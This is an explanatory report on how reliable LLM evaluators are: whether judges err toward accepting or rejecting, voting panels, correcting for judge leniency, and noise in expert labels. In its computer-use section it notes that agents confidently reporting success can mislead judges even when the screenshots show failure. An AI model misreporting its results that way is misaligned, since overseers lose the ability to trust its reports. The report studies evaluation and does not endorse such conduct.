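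Researchers can test whether a result depends on one model's habits by using several models to make the negatives. Lin and colleagues trained their main detector on errors written by Qwen3-32B, then tested it on errors from Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Its detection rate on whole reviews fell by three to four points with Mistral's errors and stayed the same or rose by three points with Llama's. These changes are reassuringly smaller than the differences of 14 and 19 points that Hassell and colleagues found for two evaluators when they changed the model that wrote the edits. But all three of Lin and colleagues' models followed the same taxonomy and instructions, so their errors could all be unrealistic in the same way. Similar detection rates therefore don't show that the errors resemble natural ones.

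A team can check for traces of construction by training a simple classifier to separate the negatives from the acceptable outputs using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and common words. The classifier's inputs shouldn't include the source documents, and both versions of an output should go in the same split, either training or test. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that these features don't distinguish the negatives from the acceptable outputs, provided the test set is large enough. With 20 negatives and 20 acceptable outputs in the test set, an uninformative classifier will usually score between about 0.32 and 0.68. With 200 of each, the range narrows to about 0.44 to 0.56.

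A high AUROC for the simple classifier doesn't prove that the evaluator relies on the same surface features. Some surface differences are part of the failure itself, as when an output is shorter because it omits a warning. The team can check by comparing the evaluator's detection rate on negatives that the classifier recognises with its rate on negatives that the classifier mistakes for acceptable outputs. If the evaluator catches mostly the recognisable ones, its overall detection rate is probably higher than it would be on natural failures without those features. The team can also have the model that planted the errors make harmless edits as controls, which can show whether the evaluator is responding to that model's style.

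## Do LLM evaluators err toward accepting or toward rejecting?

LLM evaluators err in both directions, and the same model can accept too much on one task and reject too much on another. At one extreme, a study found that most LLM judges missed over three quarters of the bad feedback that AI systems had written for students. At the other, a company that makes AI tools for schools found that more than 99% of its evaluators' rejections on a test set were false alarms.

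### Judges that accept almost everything

Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of feedback on faulty student programs. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results and the feedback. It listed the student's mistakes and then marked each piece of feedback valid or invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and 16.2% of the valid feedback.

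The prompt may have made the evaluator more lenient. It included a warning that the feedback might be invalid, but it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, and the verdict in its worked example was "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that examples that are mostly positive can raise an evaluator's acceptance rate.

When failures are rare, leniency can inflate a pass rate only slightly. Experts accepted 92.8% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, so a judge that accepted everything would overrate that system by 7.2 points. The largest error by any single judge was a 17.6-point underestimate, from a judge that estimated that 75.2% of this system's feedback was valid.

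Majority voting does little when most judges are lenient, and it caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. It was also less affected by missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and the majority rule in effect counted them as rejections. The majority rule's estimates of a system's share of valid feedback were off by up to 14.8 points before the researchers repaired the data and up to 4.8 points afterwards. The veto's estimates were off by at most 2.8 points.

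That error is small mostly because two kinds of mistake offset each other. In 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 failures, the veto would accept about 52 failures and reject about 42 valid pieces, giving an estimated failure rate of 6.5%, close to the true 7.5%. If 200 of the 1,000 were failures, the same veto would give an estimate of 9.8% instead of 20%. Setting the threshold of four also requires labelled data, and a different failure rate may require a different threshold.

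A lower veto threshold would catch more failures but also reject a lot of valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so a rule that rejects whenever any judge objects could catch at most 74% of it. The judges unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid feedback, so this rule could also reject up to 42% of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a Youden's J of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the four-vote veto. A team that wants to catch individual failures might therefore prefer the single judge, if it can tolerate the false alarms.

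### Correcting the judges with a regression

Jain and colleagues also tried to estimate how lenient each judge was and correct for it. Let *g*<sub>i</sub> be the share of system *i*'s outputs that are acceptable, *f*<sub>j</sub> judge *j*'s false-alarm rate and *q*<sub>j</sub> its failure detection rate. The share of the system's outputs that the judge should accept is then

*P*<sub>ij</sub> = *g*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>j</sub>) + (1 − *g*<sub>i</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>j</sub>).

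The first term covers acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, and the second covers failures that it accepts. With 14 systems and 14 judges, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns. A program searches for the values of the unknowns that best reproduce the observed rates, with penalties for departing from what experts measured on the labelled systems. The penalty on the failure detection rates has the largest weight.

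The labels are needed because a high acceptance rate could come from either a good system or lenient judges. Without labelled systems, the largest error was 15.8 points. One labelled system was enough to match the best voting rule, and five reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

The 1.2-point error is an average over six tests, each of which held out one system. The systems were so similar that guessing the held-out system was as good as the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have given an average error of only 2.3 points. Labelling the outputs of five systems took about 200 person-hours. The regression estimates only how many outputs are bad, not which ones.

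The method assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every system, but the study's results suggest that this is only roughly true. Experts accepted 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback, and a veto panel with the average rates would have overestimated that share by more than five points. The actual panel's largest error was only 2.8 points, so it must have been stricter with GPT-4 than with the other systems.

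Other work gives stronger reasons for doubt. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) had seven judges compare correct answers with flawed ones, using flaws written first by GPT-4o and then by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven scored lower on Claude's flaws, by 17.8 points on average, although their ranking largely held. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that even moderate changes in a judge's error rates between systems can distort estimates, especially comparisons of two systems. Suppose the regression gives a judge a detection rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, but the judge rejects 6% of a new system's acceptable outputs. If 7.5% of that system's outputs are failures, correcting the judge's verdicts with the regression's rates would give an estimated failure rate of about 16%.

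### Newer judges

Most of the judges in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones often detect far more errors, but not all of them are stricter. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled records of AI agents using a computer, 57% of which were failures. The judges wrongly accepted three runs for every one they wrongly rejected, and most of their mistakes were accepting an unfinished task as a success.

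One reason is that the judges relied on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's reasoning and its descriptions of its actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show that it failed. On a harder subset, mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate fell from 80% to 46%.

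Reviews of computer code show the opposite tendency. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of circuit designs written in the language Verilog. Each pair had one correct and one faulty design, which the models judged separately. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. They misapplied the rules of Verilog or invented timing and style requirements that weren't in the specification.

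| Judge | Task | Failure detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 14 judges | Feedback on student programs | under 25% | under 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on student programs | 53.5% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Computer use | 46.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 80.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 88.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hardware designs | 97.4% | 11.4% |
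| GPT-4.1 | Hardware designs | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Hardware designs | 96.5% | 1.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was lenient with computer-use agents and strict with hardware designs. GPT-4.1 varied even more between tasks. When judging student feedback, it caught at most 53.5% of the invalid feedback and rejected at most 16.2% of the valid feedback, since those were Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates and both were the highest in that study. When judging hardware designs, GPT-4.1 caught nearly all the incorrect designs but rejected more than half of the correct ones.

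The prompt accounts for some of the strictness. Mahmud's standard prompt instructed the models not to assume that code with valid syntax works correctly, and to give the verdict before the reason. Asking the models to trace the design step by step before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Tracing after the verdict didn't help. But reasoning first doesn't guarantee that a judge will detect failures, since the judges of student feedback missed them despite writing an analysis before each verdict.

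*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct programs, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated that study with six newer models and compared both sets using the same scoring. When asked only for a verdict, the original models rejected 41.9% of correct programs and the newer ones rejected 14.9%. When also asked to explain and fix any problem, the original models rejected 60.7% and the newer ones 20.3%.

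Some of the remaining false alarms were faulty programs that had been mislabelled as correct. After checking the labels, Farrag put the two rates at 3.7% and 5.9%. The search for faulty programs concentrated on those the models had rejected, so it may have missed some that they accepted. On the labels used for the main analysis, the models accepted only about 1% of faulty programs.

Different models can also lean in opposite directions on the same task. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether responses respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar missed up to 20 violations for every false alarm, and adding examples to the prompt reduced that to about five.

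### MagicSchool's false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers and students, changed 21 of its evaluators. Each evaluator checks for one type of failure, such as excessive praise, a factual error or a mishandled sign of distress. When an evaluator rejects an output, an analyst may review it and decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system moderates live conversations.

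Over six months, MagicSchool's evaluators made 2.5 million assessments and recorded 140,000 failures. A second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of these failures, but it could also be wrong, so the share of false alarms may not be 94%. If the second judge confirmed only 25% of the genuine failures and none of the false alarms, the 6% it confirmed would mean that 24% of the recorded failures were genuine.

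The company made three changes, in different combinations for different evaluators:

- **Unanimous panels.** The same judge model assesses an output up to five times with the same rubric, and the panel rejects the output only if every run does. The first acceptance ends the process, so most outputs need little more than one run. Split verdicts go to a lower-priority list.
- **A choice of judge model.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 became the judge for most questions of tone, writing and teaching, while GPT-5.4 took on many of the structural and mathematical checks.
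- **Softened rubrics.** A failure had to be unambiguous, or dominate the response, or show in the response as a whole rather than in one item on a checklist.

Softening substantially changed the rubric for excessive praise. The old version could fail a response for three phrases of excessive praise close together, even if the response also gave useful corrections. To fail a response, the new version requires at least five phrases, and the praise must be quotable, be obvious on a careful first reading, visibly displace educational content, and form the main substance of the response.

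In an early trial on three evaluators, increasing the number of runs from one to three reduced rejections by about 40% with the rubric unchanged. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes caused most of the overall reduction, but they didn't test the three changes separately.

The evaluators were tested on two synthetic sets. The first had 2,482 ordinary responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to prompts designed to be difficult. Nobody labelled the whole set, so it measured how often the evaluators rejected a response, not how often they were right. The second had 570 egregious failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student's essay mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the AI comments only on the writing.

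| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections on the 2,482 ordinary responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Rejections that a later audit confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Egregious failures caught, range across evaluators | 73.3–100% | 100% |

All 21 evaluators assessed each response, so one response could receive several rejections. The drop in false alarms is large enough to be convincing, even though the company tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 responses. The rise in confirmed failures is less certain, because people reviewed all 88 rejections after the change, whereas the earlier audit used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 earlier rejections. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or truncated responses, which are weak evidence of whether the new evaluators notice bad teaching.

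### What egregious cases leave out

The evaluators still caught every egregious failure after softening, so softening didn't disable them. But the test didn't measure the effect on subtle failures, because Rohlfs and colleagues deliberately excluded them by dropping cases that people considered borderline or on which people and LLM judges disagreed. They also rejected any configuration of the most safety-critical evaluators that missed an egregious case, so those evaluators had to score perfectly to be selected.

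Requiring a unanimous vote to reject affects subtle failures much more than obvious ones. If a single run rejects an output with probability *p*, then *k* independent runs all reject it with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Chance that one run rejects the output | Three runs, unanimous | Five runs, unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% |
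| 30% | 3% | 0.2% |

A five-run panel almost eliminates a false alarm that appears in 30% of runs, but it misses 92% of the genuine failures that a single run would catch 60% of the time. A test set of failures that every run catches would show almost none of this loss.

Softening a rubric can also change what counts as a failure. If the rubric no longer fails a response for one sycophantic sentence, an evaluator that accepts such responses is following its instructions, but an expert who still considers them failures would see a lower detection rate. MagicSchool may reasonably decide that minor cases aren't worth an analyst's time, but it should decide this before measuring the evaluator. Otherwise, a more lenient definition can hide failures that the evaluator missed.

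A team that softens a rubric can check the effect by running the old and new evaluators on the same moderate and subtle failures, labeled by experts who know which failures matter. Any planted failures shouldn't be too easy to catch. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's judges missed real faults 28 times out of 504, but missed simple planted ones only nine times out of 504.

### Panels and voting rules

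The four-vote veto and MagicSchool's unanimous panels both reject an output if at least *m* of *k* judgements reject it. Lowering *m* can only raise the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The choice of *m* therefore sets the evaluator's threshold, and the right setting depends on whether the individual judges err toward accepting or toward rejecting.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the reverse of MagicSchool's rule, accepting a database query only if every judge accepted it. The best single judge had a Youden's J of just under 0.4, and some judges accepted over 60% of incorrect queries. With each added judge, the panel accepted fewer incorrect queries but also fewer correct ones, so J improved only slightly. The results depended heavily on which model had written the queries.

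Neither rejecting a solution after any objection nor requiring unanimous objections works in every setting. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) drew 16 judgements of each solution and limited how many correct solutions a rule could reject. In some settings, rejecting after any objection exceeded this limit, while rejecting only when all 16 judgements were objections stayed within it and caught 20% to 33% of faulty solutions. In other settings, rejecting after any objection stayed within the limit and caught 83% of faulty solutions.

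Panels add less information than their size suggests because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the number of independent votes in a panel as

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far less often than nine independent judges of that quality would have been. The questions came from a dataset built to study human disagreement, but the panel was also worth about two votes on a separate test of which response people prefer.

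The mix of judges on a panel matters too. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found that a panel of seven code judges wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was close. The panel had more strict judges than lenient ones, which may explain part of the increase.

Running one judge several times helps only if its mistakes vary between runs. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong verdict on a fifth of the rubric items. On those items, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, and the majority of nine votes was never right. Mahmud's judges gave the same verdict in all five runs on 93% to 94% of designs, and majority voting did not improve their accuracy. MagicSchool's panels could reduce false alarms because many of its evaluators' rejections were not reproducible.

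### How rare failures change the picture

Which error is more common also depends on the system's failure rate. In 1,000 outputs with failure rate *x*, an evaluator misses 1,000*x*(1 − *q*) failures and raises 1,000(1 − *x*)*f* false alarms. The next table applies these formulas to a judge that catches 25% of failures (*q* = 0.25) and rejects 4% of acceptable outputs (*f* = 0.04), which are roughly the rates of the lenient judges of student feedback.

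| Failure rate | Missed failures per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 375 | 20 | 86% |
| 7.5% | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 40 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 40 | 0.6% |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, this lenient judge has the same precision that MagicSchool's evaluators had before the changes. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that an evaluator can raise many false alarms without being strict. Softening this judge's rubric would reduce the false alarms, but it would probably also lower its already poor detection rate.

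The computer-use judges wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected, partly because 57% of the runs were failures. If only 5% had been failures, the same error rates would have produced about eight wrong rejections for every wrong acceptance.

A team therefore can't infer whether an evaluator errs toward accepting or rejecting from its rejections, or from a study of the same model on another task. It has to measure both error rates for each evaluator, and measure them again whenever the model, prompt, rubric or voting rule changes. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products' answers had not become less accurate.

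## What if the expert labels are themselves too generous or inconsistent?

Validation measures an evaluator's error rates against expert labels, so mistakes in the labels distort those rates. Experts who accept nearly everything may have seen only good outputs, but they may also have been lenient, hurried or unsure what the rubric required.

In the referral study by Gaber and colleagues, clinicians accepted about 97% of the matches between diagnoses and medical specialties, but one clinician rejected 9.15% and the other three rejected hardly any. Clinicians 1 and 2 reviewed the same 200 patients, and Clinicians 3 and 4 reviewed another 200, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the gap.

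| Clinician | "Correct" | Less than ideal but acceptable | "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 4 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The percentages imply that Clinician 2 rejected about 25 of roughly 270 matches, and Clinician 1 rejected none. A team with only Clinician 1's labels would have no failures to test an evaluator on.

The scale made acceptance easy because it defined "Incorrect" as having no logical connection to the diagnosis, so a poor but related specialty still passed. A stricter cut-off would also change which clinician looks strict. If only "Correct" counted as a pass, Clinician 4 would have the highest failure rate, at 31%, and Clinicians 2 and 3 would both be at 18%. Gaber and colleagues attribute the differences to experience and individual judgement. Someone would have to review the 25 disputed matches to tell whether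 they were real errors.

### What wrong labels do to the measured rates

Suppose a sample of 200 outputs contains ten failures. An evaluator rejects eight of the failures and four of the 190 acceptable outputs. The experts label four of the ten failures acceptable. The evaluator's measured performance then depends on which four they mislabeled.

| | Failure detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of rejections that are correct |
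|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 8/10 = 80% | 4/190 = 2.1% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Measured, if the experts also missed both failures that the evaluator missed | 6/6 = 100% | 6/194 = 3.1% | 6/12 = 50% |
| Measured, if the evaluator caught all four that the experts missed | 4/6 = 67% | 8/194 = 4.1% | 4/12 = 33% |

The evaluator appears to detect every failure when it overlooks the same ones as the experts, and it scores worst when it finds failures they overlooked. If the experts missed all ten failures, the evaluator's eight correct rejections would count as false alarms, and a program that accepted everything would seem better. Tuning the evaluator to match these labels would make it more likely to miss real failures. With 100 failures instead of ten, the same four mistakes would change an 80% detection rate by only about three points.

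Experts can also reject acceptable outputs by mistake, and when failures are rare, a few such errors can greatly lower an evaluator's measured specificity. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases with imperfect reference labels. They studied labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports, but the arithmetic is the same for human labels. When 90% of cases were positive and the labels wrongly called 10% of those negative, a perfect model's measured specificity fell to about 53%. For an evaluator, this would mean that experts wrongly rejected 900 of 9,000 acceptable outputs, so a perfect evaluator would reject only the 1,000 real failures among the 1,900 outputs labelled as failures.

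If 1% of outputs are real failures and experts wrongly reject 1% of the acceptable ones, their labels will contain about as many false failures as real ones. A perfect evaluator would then seem to catch only about half of the labeled failures.

Both kinds of mistake enter the measured detection rate *q*′. Let *x* be the failure rate, *m* the share of failures that experts miss and *w* the share of acceptable outputs that they wrongly reject. If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's, then

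*q*′ = [*x*(1 − *m*)*q* + (1 − *x*)*wf*] / [*x*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *x*)*w*],

where *q* and *f* are the evaluator's true detection and false-alarm rates. With a failure rate of 5%, experts who miss 40% of failures and wrongly reject 1% of acceptable outputs would make a true detection rate of 80% look like 61%, if the evaluator's false-alarm rate is 2%.

Choi and colleagues extend their correction for a judge's errors to cover human errors too. Such a correction requires knowing the experts' error rates, and it assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the judge's. That assumption is doubtful for subtle failures, which the experts and the judge are both likely to miss.

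### Testing the experts

A team can estimate how many failures its experts miss by mixing unmarked controlled negative examples into their ordinary queue and counting how many of them the experts reject. The experts can know that some outputs are altered, but not which ones. Each expert should see only one version of an output, since seeing both would reveal the edit. The queue should also include harmless-edit controls, because an expert looking for tampering may reject any text that reads oddly.

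Suppose the experts accept all 200 ordinary outputs and reject 19 of 20 seeded failures. The positive labels are then believable. If the experts catch natural failures equally often, the system's failure rate is probably below 1.6%. If they reject only eight of the 20, the same 200 acceptances are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.7%. That limit assumes the true catch rate is 40%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 19% to 64%.

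The seeded failures should be sparse, because experts who keep finding errors will probably read more closely than usual. They should also include omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to spot.

Having several experts rate the same outputs shows how their strictness differs, but the usual way of combining their ratings can hide failures. *Artificial Authority* describes a study of 1,080 answers to patients' questions that used the median of three experts' labels as the correct label. All three agreed on 66.3% of the answers, and at least two agreed on 95.8%. Taking the median discards the label of a lone expert who noticed something the others missed. If each of three experts independently notices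 40% of subtle failures, 78% of those failures will be noticed by at least one expert, but only 35% will be noticed by a majority.

Automatically counting an output as a failure when only one expert rejects it would cause the opposite problem. Three experts who each wrongly reject 1% of acceptable outputs would together reject about 3%, and these mistaken rejections could outnumber the real failures. It is better to have another expert review any output that only one expert rejected.

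Written reasons make that second look easier. If an expert rejects a letter for giving the wrong dose, a colleague can check the dose, but an expert who finds the letter too cold may be applying a standard that the rubric doesn't mention. The form should ask for a short reason for acceptances too, such as the passage that meets a key criterion, because asking for reasons only after a rejection may encourage acceptance. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong figures when flagging an error meant extra work.

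Some teams adjudicate only the cases where the experts and the evaluator disagree. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented packages and functions in AI-written code, researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then rechecked every disagreement against the response and the rubric. The judge matched the resulting labels on 94% of outcomes.

Re-examining only the cases where the judge and the human reviewers disagree can correct real mistakes, since some of the judge's apparent false alarms are correct. *Artificial Authority* describes an LLM judge that flagged medicines for other conditions in an answer about asthma, an error that human reviewers had missed. But this procedure leaves in place every mistake that the humans and the judge share. It also tends to raise agreement, because labels that already match the judge never change.

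A fairer procedure is to have a new expert review the disputed outputs without knowing which verdict came from the evaluator. The same expert also reviews a random sample of the outputs that everyone accepted. The team applies the weights from stratified sampling to the results and can then report agreement before and after adjudication.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Adjudication works best when one side has made a mistake, but experts may also disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. They scored eight factors from 1 to 5, with a detailed rubric they had practised using together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation was only 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the factor, which means that roughly 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings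 came from real differences between the responses.

The lowest figure was for how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. With a pass mark of 3, the first psychiatrist would fail almost all of the responses and the second would pass them all.

Interviews explained the gap. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their mean scores of 2.1 and 3.8 gives about 3, which doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's standard.

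Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve disagreements like this. A team could decide whether its product must give the reminder and write that into the rubric. This would make the labels more consistent, although the psychiatrists would still disagree about good practice. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters reached substantial agreement on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters weren't clinical experts, but they used criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write. Their agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, though a psychiatrist might reach different verdicts.

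Some outputs will remain debatable under any practical rubric. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria have several valid interpretations, so a rater may find more than one rating reasonable. Most validations make each rater choose one rating, then combine the choices into a single "gold" label. If people and language models resolve the same ambiguity differently, the comparison counts the difference as an error by the LLM judge.

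Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for a response set, which contains every rating they consider reasonable, and validate the judge against those sets. They compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the loss on a typical task may be much smaller.

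A made-up example shows how validation can favor the wrong judge. Of 100 outputs, 65 are clearly acceptable, five are clear failures, and 30 could reasonably get either verdict. When forced to choose, the experts accept all 30.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly acceptable outputs rejected, of 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline outputs rejected, of 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Clear failures rejected, of 5 | 5 | 4 |
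| Agreement with the forced-choice labels | 70% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy on the forced-choice labels | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Verdicts that fall within the response set | 100% | 99% |

The lenient evaluator scores higher on agreement and even on balanced accuracy, although it alone gives a verdict that no expert would defend. The strict evaluator may still be impractical for a team that has to review every rejection. With response sets, the team can weigh that review work separately from the missed failure.

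With response sets, hurried experts might also mark both verdicts as reasonable whenever they are unsure, so the team should report how often each expert marks both. Seeded failures also help detect this problem, because an expert who calls an obvious tenfold overdose borderline is being too generous.

### Standards that change during rating

Experts may also revise their standard as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine industry practitioners build evaluators. In the main task, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets, and the practitioners graded its outputs as good or bad. Grading the outputs was how they discovered the criteria they needed for grading.

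Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

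Some of these revisions are improvements, but an expert may also lower the standard to fit what the system usually produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar revisions and raises the question of how much people were reacting to the particular outputs they happened to see.

Experts have little basis for revising their criteria when a sample contains almost no failures. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, the two participants who graded before choosing criteria rejected two to four of their first five to ten outputs. If only 2% of outputs are failures, an expert who reads 20 outputs has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. The rubric may then lack a criterion that a failure would have suggested, and both the expert and the evaluator may accept such failures later.

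Experts should therefore see a varied set of failures while they write the rubric, including elicited or controlled ones if natural failures are scarce. Once the rubric is final, they relabel the earlier outputs and validate the evaluator on failures they haven't seen. Repeating a few early outputs near the end of the queue shows whether the experts' standard is still changing.

### Agreement between experts as a benchmark

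Because experts disagree, many studies compare the evaluator's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In HealthBench, macro-F1 was 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 for a panel of LLMs and 0.43 between clinicians.

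It is reasonable to judge a modest score against how often the experts agree with each other, since an evaluator can't agree perfectly with experts who disagree. But when nearly all labels are positive, a useless evaluator can pass this test. In the referral study, Clinicians 1 and 2 agreed on about 91% of the specialty matches if only "Incorrect" counts as a failure. A program that accepted every match would agree with Clinician 1 on 100% and with Clinician 2 on 91%, for an average of more than 95%, which is higher than the agreement between the two clinicians.

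An evaluator's measured accuracy also depends on how disagreements between experts are scored. Gaber and colleagues also tested an LLM judge that decided whether predicted diagnoses matched patients' records. Its accuracy was 95.6% if a verdict counted as correct when either of two clinicians agreed with it, and 70.7% if both had to agree. When two clinicians disagree on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches one of them, so the first rule counts the judge as correct on every disputed case. The gap between the two figures means the clinicians disagreed on about 25% of the diagnoses. The judge agreed with individual clinicians 83% of the time, more than the 75% agreement between clinicians, but this doesn't show whose verdicts were correct.

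Comparisons with a consensus also favour the evaluator because combined labels contain less individual error than one expert's labels, which makes them easier to agree with. *Artificial Authority* describes VeriFact, a system that checks statements in clinical narratives against patients' records. VeriFact matched the clinicians' reference labels on 92.7% of sentences, while agreement between clinicians ranged from 66.6% to 88.5% for different kinds of text. If three experts are each right 85% of the time, independently, any two of them agree on about 75% of outputs. An evaluator that is also right 85% of the time would agree with their majority on about 81%, although it is no more accurate than any of them.

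The evaluator and the reference labels can also share mistakes. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that when a judge and the system it evaluates have the same gaps in knowledge, agreement may reflect "shared ignorance" rather than accurate evaluation. They regard disagreement among physicians as a ceiling on performance, but it only limits how closely an evaluator can match the physicians. The evaluator can still find errors that they miss.

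Seeded failures allow a more useful comparison, because the team can count how many the evaluator and each expert catch, and how many sound outputs each rejects. An evaluator that catches 14 of 20 seeded failures looks less weak if the experts catch only ten.

Few healthcare studies have the expert input to make such comparisons well. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare, and 13 involved no human evaluators. Among the other 36, the median number of evaluators was three. Only five studies had 20 or more, including HealthBench with 262 physicians and MedHELM with 49 clinicians. The evaluators ranged from experienced specialists to graduate students, and six studies didn't state the evaluators' credentials.

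A larger panel wouldn't help much if its members reviewed only good outputs. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend testing judges on known errors of different severity, and none of the 49 studies had done so.

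## How far can the evaluator's pass rate be trusted in use?

Once an evaluator is in use, most of its verdicts have no expert label to check them against. Its pass rate can differ from the share of acceptable outputs because it misses some failures and rejects some acceptable outputs. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 outputs are acceptable, and the evaluator catches 80% of the failures and rejects 5% of the acceptable outputs. It would catch 400 failures, miss 100 and raise 475 false alarms. The pass rate would be 91.25%, and a team that read this as the share of acceptable outputs would underestimate the true figure of 95%.

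### Why precision does not carry over

Only 400 of those 875 rejections are correct, so the evaluator's precision is 46%. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and acceptable outputs, the same evaluator would have a precision of 94%. With failure rate *x*, failure detection rate *q* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision is

*qx* / [*qx* + *f*(1 − *x*)].

The next table keeps *q* at 80% and *f* at 5% and changes only the failure rate.

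| Failure rate | Outputs rejected | Rejections that are correct | Accepted outputs that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 5% |
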